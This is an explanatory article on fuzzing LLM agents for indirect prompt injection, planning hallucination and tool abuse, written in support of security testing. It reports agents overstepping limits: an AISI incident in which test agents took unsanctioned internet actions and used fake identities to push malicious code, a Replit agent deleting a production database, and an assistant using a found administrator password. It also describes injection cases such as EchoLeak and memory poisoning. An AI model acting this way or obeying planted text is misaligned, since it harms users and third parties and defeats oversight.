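# Fuzzing LLM agents for indirect prompt injection, planning hallucination and tool abuse

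## The parts of an LLM agent and the parts of a fuzzer

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a program, the fuzzer, generates many inputs, runs the software on each one, and keeps the inputs that trigger new behavior or a fault. Programmers have used it since the late 1980s to find faults in operating-system utilities, browsers and open-source libraries. Around 2023, researchers began applying it to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, and then to LLM agents. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses and carries out steps toward a user's goal by calling tools, which are ordinary functions such as one that reads a mailbox or runs a script.

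A conventional fuzzer mostly looks for crashes, but people who deploy LLM agents worry about different failures. An agent may follow instructions that a stranger planted in a document (indirect prompt injection), build its plan on something false (planning hallucination), or make a tool call that nobody authorised (tool abuse). In each case, the program can run to the end without an error message. Most parts of a fuzzer therefore need rebuilding before they can help find these failures.

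### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it. The model produces only text, so the code carries out actions such as opening a mailbox, then adds the results to the text the model reads next.

1. The code sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a name, a short description and the expected arguments for each.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its arguments.
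3. The code runs that tool and appends the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation again, now longer by one result, and answers with another tool call or with a final reply to the user.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the final reply comes or the code reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Take an office assistant with four tools. With `read_mail` it fetches messages from the user's inbox, with `search_files` it finds documents on the company's shared drive and returns their text, with `send_mail` it sends a message from the user's account, and with `run_script` it executes a short program. The user asks it to total this week's invoices and mail the sum to the accountant. If all goes well, the run might look like this:

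| Step | Tool call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `read_mail(since="Monday", subject="invoice")` | Two messages: one contains an invoice for €840, the other says that two more invoices are on the shared drive |
| 2 | `search_files(query="invoice", since="Monday")` | Two documents, for €1,150 and €320 |
| 3 | `run_script(code="print(840 + 1150 + 320)")` | 2310 |
| 4 | `send_mail(to="accountant", body="This week's invoices come to €2,310.")` | Sent |

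A trace is an ordered record, like this one, of the agent's tool calls and their results in one run. The user wrote only one sentence of what the model read here. Apart from the developer's tool list, most of the rest came from suppliers, and their words reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's. Nobody fixed the order of the calls in advance, so on another run the assistant might search the drive first, or do the sum without a script. The trace also doesn't prove that the total is right, because step 4 would look the same if the assistant had missed a fourth invoice.

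*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists memory and skills as further components beside the model and the tools. Memory is what an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Skills are add-ons that third parties publish in marketplaces and users install. The paper's example is Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user asks it to repair a reported bug and then check the repair with a security scanner. The agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, replaces the faulty code and calls the scanner. An attacker controls the server on which the scanner runs, so the scanner's report, like a supplier's invoice, is outside data that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote.

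### Random input, coverage and crashes

According to his page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Barton Miller assigned the first fuzzing exercise in autumn 1988, in a graduate operating systems course. The resulting study appeared in a journal in December 1990. One of its authors had been working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and the programs at the other end crashed when they should not have.

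In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. On each of the six systems where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of those tested crashed or hung. They did not check whether the others produced correct output. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) treats this result as the baseline for the next three decades of research, which looked for feedback and search strategies that would find bugs faster than random input.

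One popular approach was to keep the inputs that reach new code. Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL) does this in a loop. The user supplies one or more valid example files, called seeds. AFL takes one from its queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and alters it repeatedly. The procedure that alters it, called the mutator, flips bits, overwrites numbers with values such as 0 or −1, and copies blocks from one seed into another.

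AFL then runs the program on each altered file. Instructions that a special compiler inserts at every branch record the run's route through the code, and this record is the fuzzer's feedback. If the run made a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier run had made, AFL adds the altered file to the queue as a new seed. If the program crashes or exceeds its time limit, AFL saves the file as a finding. The oracle is the rule that decides what counts as a failure. A campaign is one complete effort against one target, with a fixed budget of runs or time.

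Much of this vocabulary is standard in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018). Its definition of fuzzing requires the fuzzer to draw inputs from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. An agent that reads mail from strangers has a very wide range of expected inputs, so it is much less obvious where the unexpected ones begin.

A small calculation shows how much the feedback is worth. Suppose an image library reads a file only if its first four bytes hold a particular signature. A fuzzer that fills those bytes at random hits the signature once in 256⁴ tries, or about 4.3 billion. The thesis *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) makes the same point about narrow conditions in general: blind mutation is extremely unlikely to satisfy them. Now suppose that the library checks the bytes one at a time. Once the first byte matches,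 execution passes a branch that no earlier input had passed, and AFL keeps that file. From there it needs only the second byte. At an average of 256 tries per byte, the whole signature takes about 1,024 tries, plus however many AFL spends altering the wrong part of the file. (A library that compares all four bytes in one instruction gives no such partial credit. RedQueen, a later fuzzer that Manès and colleagues describe, gets round this by recording the values on both sides of each comparison.)

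A fuzzer also has to divide its effort among its seeds. A seed's energy is the number of altered inputs the fuzzer makes from it before moving on. AFL gives every seed it selects roughly the same energy, while its variant AFLFast gives more to seeds on paths that few inputs have taken. In a 24-hour comparison that Manès and colleagues report, AFLFast found three bugs that AFL missed, and it found six others on average seven times faster than AFL did.

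All of this assumes that a new branch means new behaviour. That is reasonable in ordinary code. A programmer writes a branch because the program should do something different there, so an input that takes it for the first time probably exercises something untested. Manès and colleagues also cite some supporting evidence, a report in which a 1% increase in code coverage went with a 0.92% increase in the percentage of bugs found.

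Crashes were an equally lucky choice of oracle. The operating system reports a fatal error by itself, so the tester doesn't have to specify what the program should do. And since a correct program should not crash on any input, a crash is rarely a false alarm. Google's OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016, uses this oracle to fuzz open-source projects continuously and for free. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) claims that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false positive rate, and contrasts it with scanners that rely on AI agents alone. Kilian and Ingram work at Google, so they have a stake in the comparison, though it fits with how the oracle works.

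The oracle misses some errors. If a memory error overwrites a pointer with an address that happens to be valid, the program may finish normally with a wrong result, and the fuzzer records nothing. Developers therefore add checks that turn silent errors into crashes. AddressSanitizer, for example, checks memory accesses as the program makes them, with a 73% slowdown. Zalewski goes further and suggests making the program abort whenever two arithmetic libraries give different answers to the same sum, or whenever an image library decodes one file in two different ways. With such checks, a fuzzer can find violations of any property that a tester can state in code. Agent testers also depend on such checks, and stating the property is often the hard part for them.

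Purely random input still finds failures that a modern fuzzer misses. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran the original random-input tools and AFL++, a modern fuzzer descended from AFL, on ten Linux utilities, testing both the human-written version of each and a version that a coding agent had written from the manual. Of 24 distinct failures, 19 were in the human-written versions. AFL++ found all seven hangs, and random input found four of them. AFL++ also found ten crashes, and random input found seven different ones. Three of those seven were in `less`, a text pager that AFL++ could not test because the AFL++ harness did not support a terminal.

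Two practical problems from that study also arise when testing agents. A person had to judge whether a program had hung, because a calculator working out a number with hundreds of thousands of digits looks the same as one that is stuck. Random input to a command shell can also run real commands, including a reboot, so Shafique and colleagues kept such programs inside isolated containers. An assistant with `run_script` should be isolated in the same way.

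Fuzzers differ in how much they observe of each run. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's, observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also uses some internal record of the run, such as AFL's record of branches. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's full logic and solves for inputs that would take a chosen path, which is thorough but slow. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are not always clearly separated. Fuzzers also differ in what they try to reach. A directed fuzzer, such as AFLGo, favours seeds that help it reach particular places in the program, while AFL looks for anything new.

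With the office assistant, a black-box tester sees only outcomes, such as whether an email went to the wrong address. A grey-box tester also sees the trace. A directed tester chooses a dangerous operation in advance, most likely `run_script`, and searches for text that makes the assistant call it.

### From chat models to agents

The first language-model fuzzers were black-box and aimed at chat models. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) was modeled on AFL and looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Its seeds were human-written templates, and it generated effective new templates even when the seeds varied in quality.

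*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. It keeps the classical steps but carries them out differently. Flipping bits in an English sentence yields nonsense, so its mutators call another language model to rephrase, expand or shorten a prompt, write a similar one, or combine two.

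Coverage had no obvious counterpart, so Yu and colleagues used attack success as feedback. In a preparation stage, their fuzzer applies each of M mutators to every seed and tries the results against D defences. A seed's score is its number of successes divided by M × D. The best seeds go on to a second stage, which gets most of the budget. The oracle checks the model's reply, for instance for a secret that the developer had told the model to keep. Within two hours, the resulting prompts took seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts in a public contest. Yu and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to resist such attacks, and the fuzzer still succeeded, though less easily than before. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the resistance of current ones.

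With a chat model, one run is one prompt and one reply, and the worst outcome is a bad piece of text. In an agent, the fuzzer's text usually arrives inside something else, such as an invoice, while the model is working on the user's task. The text has no effect unless the agent opens that invoice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may also recognise and ignore an inserted instruction unrelated to the user's request, so a mutator has to take the user's task into account. The harm is an action, which may come several calls after the agent reads the text. An oracle that checks only the final reply would miss it, because the agent can report the correct total to the user after emailing the invoices to a stranger.

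A fuzzer can still work from the final outcome alone, as AgentVigil, a black-box fuzzer for agents, does. But unlike a chat model, which returns a single reply, an agent also leaves a trace. *VeriGrey* uses the sequence of tools in the trace the way AFL used branches, because an agent's code can run through the same branches while the agent does entirely different things. Suppose an altered invoice leads the office assistant to call `search_files` a second time, which it had never done before. A grey-box fuzzer like *VeriGrey* would keep that invoice as a seed, even though the assistant sent no mail to the wrong person and still got the total right.

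## The three threat categories and how to tell them apart

A grey-box fuzzer can detect that a trace is new, but it needs an oracle to determine whether anything went wrong. An oracle built for indirect prompt injection will usually miss a planning hallucination, so for each failure it helps to ask where the fault came from, where in the run it shows, and what check would detect it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. Testers call the user's request the "user task" and the attacker's goal the "injection task". A planning hallucination needs no attacker. The model itself produces a plan or step that is based on something false or breaks a constraint of the task. Tool abuse is a tool call that the agent can technically make but whose effect the user or operator did not authorise. Whatever led the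 agent to make the call, the tool's code or permissions allowed more than the task needed.

| Category | Where the fault comes from | Where it shows | Oracle that would detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker's text in a mail, file, web page or other tool result | In the plan, and then in a tool call that serves the injection task | A check for the effect that the injection task was meant to have |
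| Planning hallucination | The model's own error | In the plan, or in a tool call with no basis in the task | A comparison of the plan and trace with the task's constraints and with what the agent had read |
| Tool abuse | Tool code or permissions that allow too much | In the tool call and its effects | A rule about permitted calls, or a monitor that watches files and network connections |

The oracles differ in how much the tester has to know beforehand. For injection, the tester wrote the injection task and so knows exactly what to look for. For planning hallucination, the tester needs the task's constraints in a form that a program can check. For tool abuse, somebody has to write down what the agent may do, because a user's request for a total of this week's invoices doesn't specify that.

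### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model. The *Agentic Security* slides (Sotiropoulos, 2026) give the definition used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Direct injections overwrite the developer's standing instructions, while indirect ones work through inputs from external sources. A fuzzer can look for direct injections by varying the user's message. To find indirect ones, it must leave that message unchanged, alter external content, and wait for the agent to read it.

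Sotiropoulos's example is a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails an organisation, and a user later makes a routine request for the assistant to summarise the thread. Instructions hidden in the email lead the assistant to gather earlier messages and attachments and send them outside the organisation, without the user clicking on anything.

*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking separately from prompt injection. Jailbreaking aims at forbidden content, so an oracle for jailbreaks can look for that content in the reply. An injection task may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, which is wrong only because the user did not want it, so a content filter would find nothing forbidden.

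### Planning hallucination and its neighbours

A factual hallucination in a chat is a false statement in the reply, such as a mention of a fourth invoice that doesn't exist. If the office assistant invents that invoice, it adds the amount to the total and mails the sum to the accountant. Sometimes a tool exposes the error, for instance by reporting that a file does not exist, and the agent recovers. The final reply is then correct, and the faulty plan is visible only in the trace.

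A plan that an attacker has redirected can produce much the same tool calls as a hallucinated one. If the assistant mails the invoices to an unknown address, the model may have made up the address or taken it from a planted instruction. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) separates such cases with a flag called the attack link, which is set only if the trace contains evidence that untrusted content crossed into the agent's memory, plan or tool decisions. Software labels the clear cases, and two reviewers label the ambiguous ones. On a 20% sample, the annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a fuzzing campaign, testers can also run the task several times without the planted text, which takes less effort. If the same unknown address still turns up, the model probably invented it.

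"Planning hallucination" is not a settled term. The testing tool PDoctor runs agents on generated tasks to find what its developers call "erroneous planning", a term that doesn't imply the model made anything up. In their survey of agent security, He and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, listing it beside catastrophic forgetting and misunderstanding as separate technical faults that originate in the model. Under their scheme, an assistant that invents a file has hallucinated, but one that drops the words "this week's" halfway through the task has forgotten or misunderstood something. Applying the narrow usage requires knowing what went wrong inside the model, which a tester usually can't observe. The broader usage is more practical for testing because comparing the trace with the task can reveal both faults.

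### Four runs of the office assistant

Four variants of the invoice task show the boundaries between the categories. In the first, a supplier's email contains planted instructions to have money transferred to a new account, and the assistant passes them on to the accountant. This is indirect prompt injection, even though `send_mail` is the expected tool and the accountant is the expected recipient. An oracle that checks only the recipient would miss the attack. The tester has to check the message for the account number, which is easy if the tester chose the number.

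A planning hallucination can happen without anyone planting anything. For example, the assistant might write a script that opens `invoices_total.xlsx`, a file that appears in neither the user's request nor any tool result. A program can search the trace for the origin of every file name, but it will raise some false alarms because the assistant often has good reason to start a search by guessing a name.

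In another run, the plan is sound. The assistant finds a script on the shared drive that a colleague downloaded to add up invoices, and runs it. The script prints the right total but also copies the user's files to an outside server. It contains no instructions addressed to the model, and a human employee might well have run it too. This is tool abuse, because `run_script` executes whatever it receives with the user's full rights. Security testers would call it a source-to-sink flaw, because data from an untrusted source reaches a dangerous operation. A monitor on network connections would detect the copying, but a check of the plan would not.

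The remaining variant has neither an attacker nor a false belief. One invoice sits in a folder that the assistant may not open. It finds an administrator's password in an old mail, uses it in a script, and completes the total correctly. This too is tool abuse, and the user may never notice. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists accidental harm from misaligned agent actions beside attacks on agents. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

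The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a much more serious case in July 2026. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though one agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

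That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI made the disclosure on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further incidents the same day.

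AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or instructed it to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, so its plans rested on a falsehood the testers had supplied. In some runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Tool abuse is therefore the better label. AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and 10 in 122 is not an estimate for an office assistant.

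One detail makes the incident harder to distinguish from injection. An agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The messages were outside text that changed what these agents did, much as in an indirect injection, except that the author was another agent working on the same task.

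### Is tool abuse only a consequence?

One could argue that tool abuse is not a category of its own. When an injected agent forwards the wrong mail or a confused one deletes the wrong file, the tool call is only where the damage appears. Material from security companies gives this argument some support. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* lists prompt injection, ambiguous instructions, unsafe delegation and flawed planning as causes of tool misuse. In Galileo's *OWASP ASI01*, a single attack can fall under two OWASP entries, goal hijack for the redirection and tool misuse for the resulting harm, so a tally of entries would count it twice. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the double counting by classifying each attack by its initial or dominant point of compromise.

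The category is still useful to testers. An oracle can detect an unauthorised call without determining why the agent made it, which is often unclear from the trace. The fixes also differ. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does nothing about the downloaded script, whereas a sandbox with no network access would have stopped the copying. And no injection or hallucination came before the assistant's use of the administrator's password.

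Puppala and colleagues attacked eight agent designs, first under standard settings and then with one restriction loosened at a time, such as the range of permitted tools or the strength of the sandbox. Security breaks from code-execution abuse rose from 22% of runs to 49%, while breaks from manipulated plans changed by less than ten percentage points. This suggests that permissions matter a lot for some tool abuse but little for corrupted planning.

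I would not rely on the exact figures, however, because the main experiments all used one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the paper contradicts itself on direct injection. It marks all eight designs as exposed, which requires attacks to succeed in at least 30% of runs, yet it reports an average success rate below 20%.

Testers can avoid the double counting by recording a cause and an effect for each failure. Sotiropoulos describes an incident at Replit, a coding service, in which an agent invented a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted the production database. The cause was a planning hallucination and the effect was tool abuse. Replit could have reduced the damage by denying the agent permission to delete production data, even if the model kept inventing tasks.

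### OWASP's list and AgentFence's classes

Other classifications divide the field more finely. OWASP (2025) lists ten risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and Puppala and colleagues define 14 classes of attack in AgentFence, their evaluation method. The two lists overlap with the three categories roughly as follows.

| Category | OWASP's agentic list | AgentFence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection; planning-layer manipulation; objective hijacking |
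| Planning hallucination | No entry of its own; some cases under rogue agents and cascading failures | No class |
| Tool abuse | Tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution | Tool-use hijack; code-execution abuse; authorization confusion; denial-of-wallet |
| Mostly outside the three | Supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning; insecure communication between agents; exploitation of human trust | Direct prompt injection; state injection; retrieval poisoning; web search result poisoning; multi-agent role confusion; delegation attacks; chain-of-thought leakage |

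The three categories only loosely match those in published lists. A tool server that returns planted instructions is a supply chain vulnerability on OWASP's list, but it is also a case of indirect prompt injection. Denial-of-wallet, in which an attacker makes an agent run up costs, counts as tool abuse only if someone has set a spending limit. Denial-of-wallet had the highest break rate of AgentFence's 14 classes, at 62%.

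Of the three categories, planning hallucination fits the published taxonomies worst. OWASP's slides file the Replit deletion under rogue agents, alongside agents that an attacker has compromised. Under cascading failures, they describe a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, after which other agents shut down the network. That entry covers the false alarm whether it comes from a hallucination or an injected alert. AgentFence deliberately excludes ordinary planning errors. It counts a wrong answer as a security break only when the attack link is set, so that an unreliable agent isn't mistaken for a vulnerable one. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty techniques in four domains, all of which presuppose an attacker.

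AgentFence is more useful to a fuzzer for its oracles than for its classes. Puppala and colleagues define five rules, each of which a tester can apply to a recorded trace:

- The agent called a tool that it was not allowed to use, or exceeded its budget.
- It used a permitted tool with forbidden arguments, such as a file path outside the sandbox.
- It treated a source without authority as if it could give orders, or acted under the wrong identity.
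- It stored or adopted something that violates its rules, such as a replaced goal.
- It gave a wrong answer or cited the wrong evidence, and the trace links the error to an attack.

The rules about tools and arguments apply even without an attacker, so they would also cover the assistant with the administrator's password if somebody had listed the folder as forbidden. Breaches of these rules made up 24% of the violations that Puppala and colleagues recorded. Violations of the agent's state or goal made up 31%, and a monitor that checks only tool calls could miss them.

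The three categories leave out several threats on both lists. Memory poisoning is probably the most important of these for fuzzing. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and distorted its answers weeks later. The session in which the text arrives may look normal, and the session that fails may contain no new outside text. A fuzzer that resets the agent after every run cannot find such delayed failures. When Puppala and colleagues switched off persistent memory in two of their agents, failures caused by poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%.

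Delegation between agents causes a similar problem. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant whose GitHub access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then gets the second agent to publish or delete a private repository. The second agent's trace shows a valid token and a permitted operation, so a tester would need both agents' traces to see that the second agent should never have had the token.

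False data that contains no instructions also falls outside the three categories. If a supplier sends a forged invoice, the assistant will total it correctly and mail the accountant the wrong sum. The assistant hasn't followed an attacker's instructions, invented anything or made an unauthorised call. The closest match in AgentFence would be retrieval poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading passages in otherwise relevant documents.

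Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and found that research still focuses mostly on prompt injection and the hijacking of agents through their tools, though corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are becoming central concerns. They also found that existing benchmarks underrepresent risks that build up over long tasks or in stored state.

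## Architecture features that make agents hard to fuzz

AFL's loop relies on properties of ordinary programs that LLM agents mostly lack, and each missing property disrupts the loop differently. In an ordinary program, the same file produces the same run, a small change to the file usually leaves most of the run intact, and a new branch usually means new behaviour. Runs also use few resources, and most do no harm outside the test machine.

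### Random variation between runs

A language model generates its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so a tester might expect identical runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably make an agent's runs repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 repair tasks to coding agents built from three models and two versions of the surrounding code. Each setup attempted every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the recommended temperature, for 60,000 runs in total. The success rate of a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. Rounding errors and the way a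 server groups requests can be enough to change a token, and two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Average scores hide much of the run-to-run variation on individual tasks, which matters to a fuzzer because it judges individual inputs. One of these setups solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average round. In five tries it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome was mixed on about 37% of tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the overall scores of two models had standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.7 points across three complete repeats. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same claim in another.

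Suppose the office assistant occasionally searches the shared drive before it reads the mail. If it does this while the fuzzer is testing an altered invoice, the fuzzer records a new trace and keeps the invoice, although the alteration had no effect. The fuzzer can also discard an input that works, since a planted instruction that succeeds in one run out of five has an 80% chance of failing a single trial. Repeating each run reduces both errors but uses up the budget, and the number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to claim.

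### Natural-language input

Fuzzers for chat models had already stopped flipping bits and started using another language model to rewrite inputs. This rewriting is harder for agents. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the text must lead the model both to choose the vulnerable tool and to fill in an argument that passes the checks in that tool's code. A byte-level mutator can't change what a sentence asks for, though it might produce the right characters by chance. A language model can change the request but may also reword the exact string that the code checks for. Liu and colleagues therefore use separate mutators for the request and the argument.

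It is also hard to change a prompt slightly without changing what the agent does. AFL can improve a file step by step because the target program usually behaves much the same after one byte is changed, which preserves earlier progress. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) observe in *ChainFuzzer* that a slight change in wording can lead an agent to a different plan, different tools or different arguments. If an invoice became a seed because it caused a second file search, a rephrased version may not cause that search.

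### Behaviour decided in the model

Zhang and colleagues, who built *VeriGrey*, argue that branch coverage is poor feedback for an agent:

1. Branch coverage guides a fuzzer well when a new branch means new behaviour.
2. An agent can run the same code for very different behaviour, because the model decides what to do.
3. An increase in branch coverage therefore gives no reason to think that the fuzzer has found new behaviour.

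AFL relies on the first premise. For the second, Zhang and colleagues cite two of Gemini CLI's tools, one that reads a file and one that modifies it, and write that the agent executes the same code for both. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the two tools contain different functions and a coverage monitor would therefore register the first time the agent modified a file.

Once every tool has run, however, code coverage would register little more, because new call orders and most new arguments open few new branches. For example, `send_mail` executes the same instructions whether the recipient is the accountant or a stranger. A fuzzer for the office assistant would probably cover most of the code it can reach within a few ordinary runs, and after that coverage would barely help it choose between seeds.

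Coverage feedback can also make a fuzzer keep the wrong input. If the mail server times out, the assistant's code may enter a retry branch for the first time. AFL would then keep whichever invoice it was testing, even though the invoice's wording did not cause the timeout.

The conclusion rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The experiments compare *VeriGrey*'s tool-call feedback with no feedback, so they don't show how well branch coverage would have worked. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) also argue that code coverage misses what matters in an agent, but Roychoudhury also helped develop *VeriGrey*, so this is not independent support. They add that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs.

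One proposal for such a standard, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), would count the tools, decision paths and states that a set of tests has reached, along with boundary cases and the models tried. Another approach is to measure which units of the neural network respond during testing. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes such structural measures as imperfect and hard to interpret.

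The argument against coverage applies to the model's choices. A flaw in a tool's code, however, has a location, so a fuzzer can measure how close each run came to it. Liu and colleagues choose seeds by this distance and by whether the text's meaning fits the tool, because distance alone proved unreliable. They found 34 previously unknown flaws in a test of 20 agents. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies directed grey-box fuzzing to flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources, and reports 36 of them in 16 of 20 agents.

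Plain coverage is also useful for finding programming errors in the harness, the code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents. Code that depends on the model's output made up 22% of their lines and 32% of their branches on average, so a good deal of decision-making does happen in code. The developers' own tests covered less than half of this code. Xiong and colleagues then generated tests to reach more of it and found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers had confirmed. But a test suite could cover every branch of the office assistant's harness and still miss a run in which the model mails the invoices to a stranger.

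### Long chains of steps

A coding agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve a reported issue, according to Huo and colleagues. If each step independently had a 95% chance of going as the tester intended, only 13% of runs would get through 40 steps as planned. The other 87% would use up budget without testing the intended behavior. Fewer runs may be wasted in practice, because agents can recover from a wrong step.

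Wu and colleagues tried to make agents follow chains of tool calls chosen in advance, such as searching the web, downloading a file, saving it and running it. At first they could reach only 27% of the chains. They then compared each trace with the intended chain and repaired the prompt accordingly, which raised the share to 95%. Of the 365 vulnerabilities they confirmed, 302 required more than one tool. A fuzzer that tests each tool separately would miss these, since every call in the chain can look harmless on its own.

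Long runs also make a finding harder to explain. An agent may misread the request in its first step and show no sign of it until the last. Trimming the input, as AFL does with its seeds, is less informative because if the failure disappears after the tester deletes a sentence, that sentence may have caused it, or the model's output may have varied between runs.

### Memory and shared files

Tool calls often pass data to each other through files, database records, search indexes or caches. In a fuzzing campaign, these stores can also carry the effects of one run into the next. For example, a planted instruction in run 12 might lead the office assistant to save a new account number in a note on the shared drive. In run 13 the fuzzer supplies a harmless invoice, but the assistant finds the note and sends the number to the accountant. The oracle correctly reports a failure, but the fuzzer attributes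 it to the harmless invoice. AISI's tests had a similar leak between runs because they reused accounts and files.

Resetting everything before each run prevents this, but a fuzzer has to treat a series of sessions as one input, and reset only between series, to find delayed failures such as those from poisoned memory. If the attacker's text arrives in the first session and the oracle checks the third, each trial takes three runs, and the fuzzer also has to search over what happens in the second session.

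A reset must also restore a state in which the agent can work. Xiong and colleagues found that tests reached much of the model-dependent code only when their setup included the data structures and runtime state the harness expected. If a tester empties the assistant's mailbox and drive, the assistant will report there are no invoices, and the run will end before it tests anything.

### Hidden internals

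An outsider testing a commercial agent may not be able to see its model, code or traces. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the tester learns only whether each attack succeeded, and warns that such sparse feedback can reduce fuzzing to random search. The fuzzer would then be like one that has to guess the four-byte file signature without learning when some of the bytes are right.

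The agent's developer can see much more, because their code runs the tools and can record each call even if the model belongs to another company. *VeriGrey* obtains traces this way from agents that use GPT-4.1, a closed model. A provider may also update a hosted model without telling anyone, a risk that Bhardwaj raises. If that happens during a campaign, seeds that looked promising on the old model may be useless on the new one, and the tester may not know why.

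### Slow and costly runs

The coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected came to about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls each, on average.

Fuzzing runs add up quickly. In the main comparison in *VeriGrey*, Zhang and colleagues tested two fuzzers on 97 user tasks with three models, running a separate campaign for each combination, for a total of 97 × 2 × 3 = 582 campaigns. Each campaign ended when the agent had carried out every injection task, or after 100 runs. The comparison could therefore take up to 582 × 100 = 58,200 agent runs, plus the calls to the model that rewrote the prompts.

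Estimates of the price of a run vary widely. Bhardwaj spent $227 on 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that rate, 58,200 runs would cost about $1,700. Bhardwaj also assumes that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would bring the total to between $291,000 and $873,000. The true cost of the comparison was probably much closer to $1,700, because its agents made fewer calls than a full coding agent does. When Zhang and colleagues moved on to Gemini CLI, they halved the budget to 50 runs per campaign because of the expense.

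One hundred runs is very few for a fuzzer. Even with partial credit for each correct byte, a fuzzer would need about 1,000 to match the four-byte signature. The campaigns averaged 8.7 injection tasks each, so the fuzzer had only 11 or 12 runs per task. Repeating every run five times would have left about two different inputs per task. With so few runs, an agent fuzzer depends heavily on good seeds and a mutator that rarely produces useless inputs.

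### Tools with real effects

An agent under test can send real mail, spend real money or delete real files. A tester can guard against this by replacing the tools, confining them or undoing their effects, but each method makes the test somewhat less realistic.

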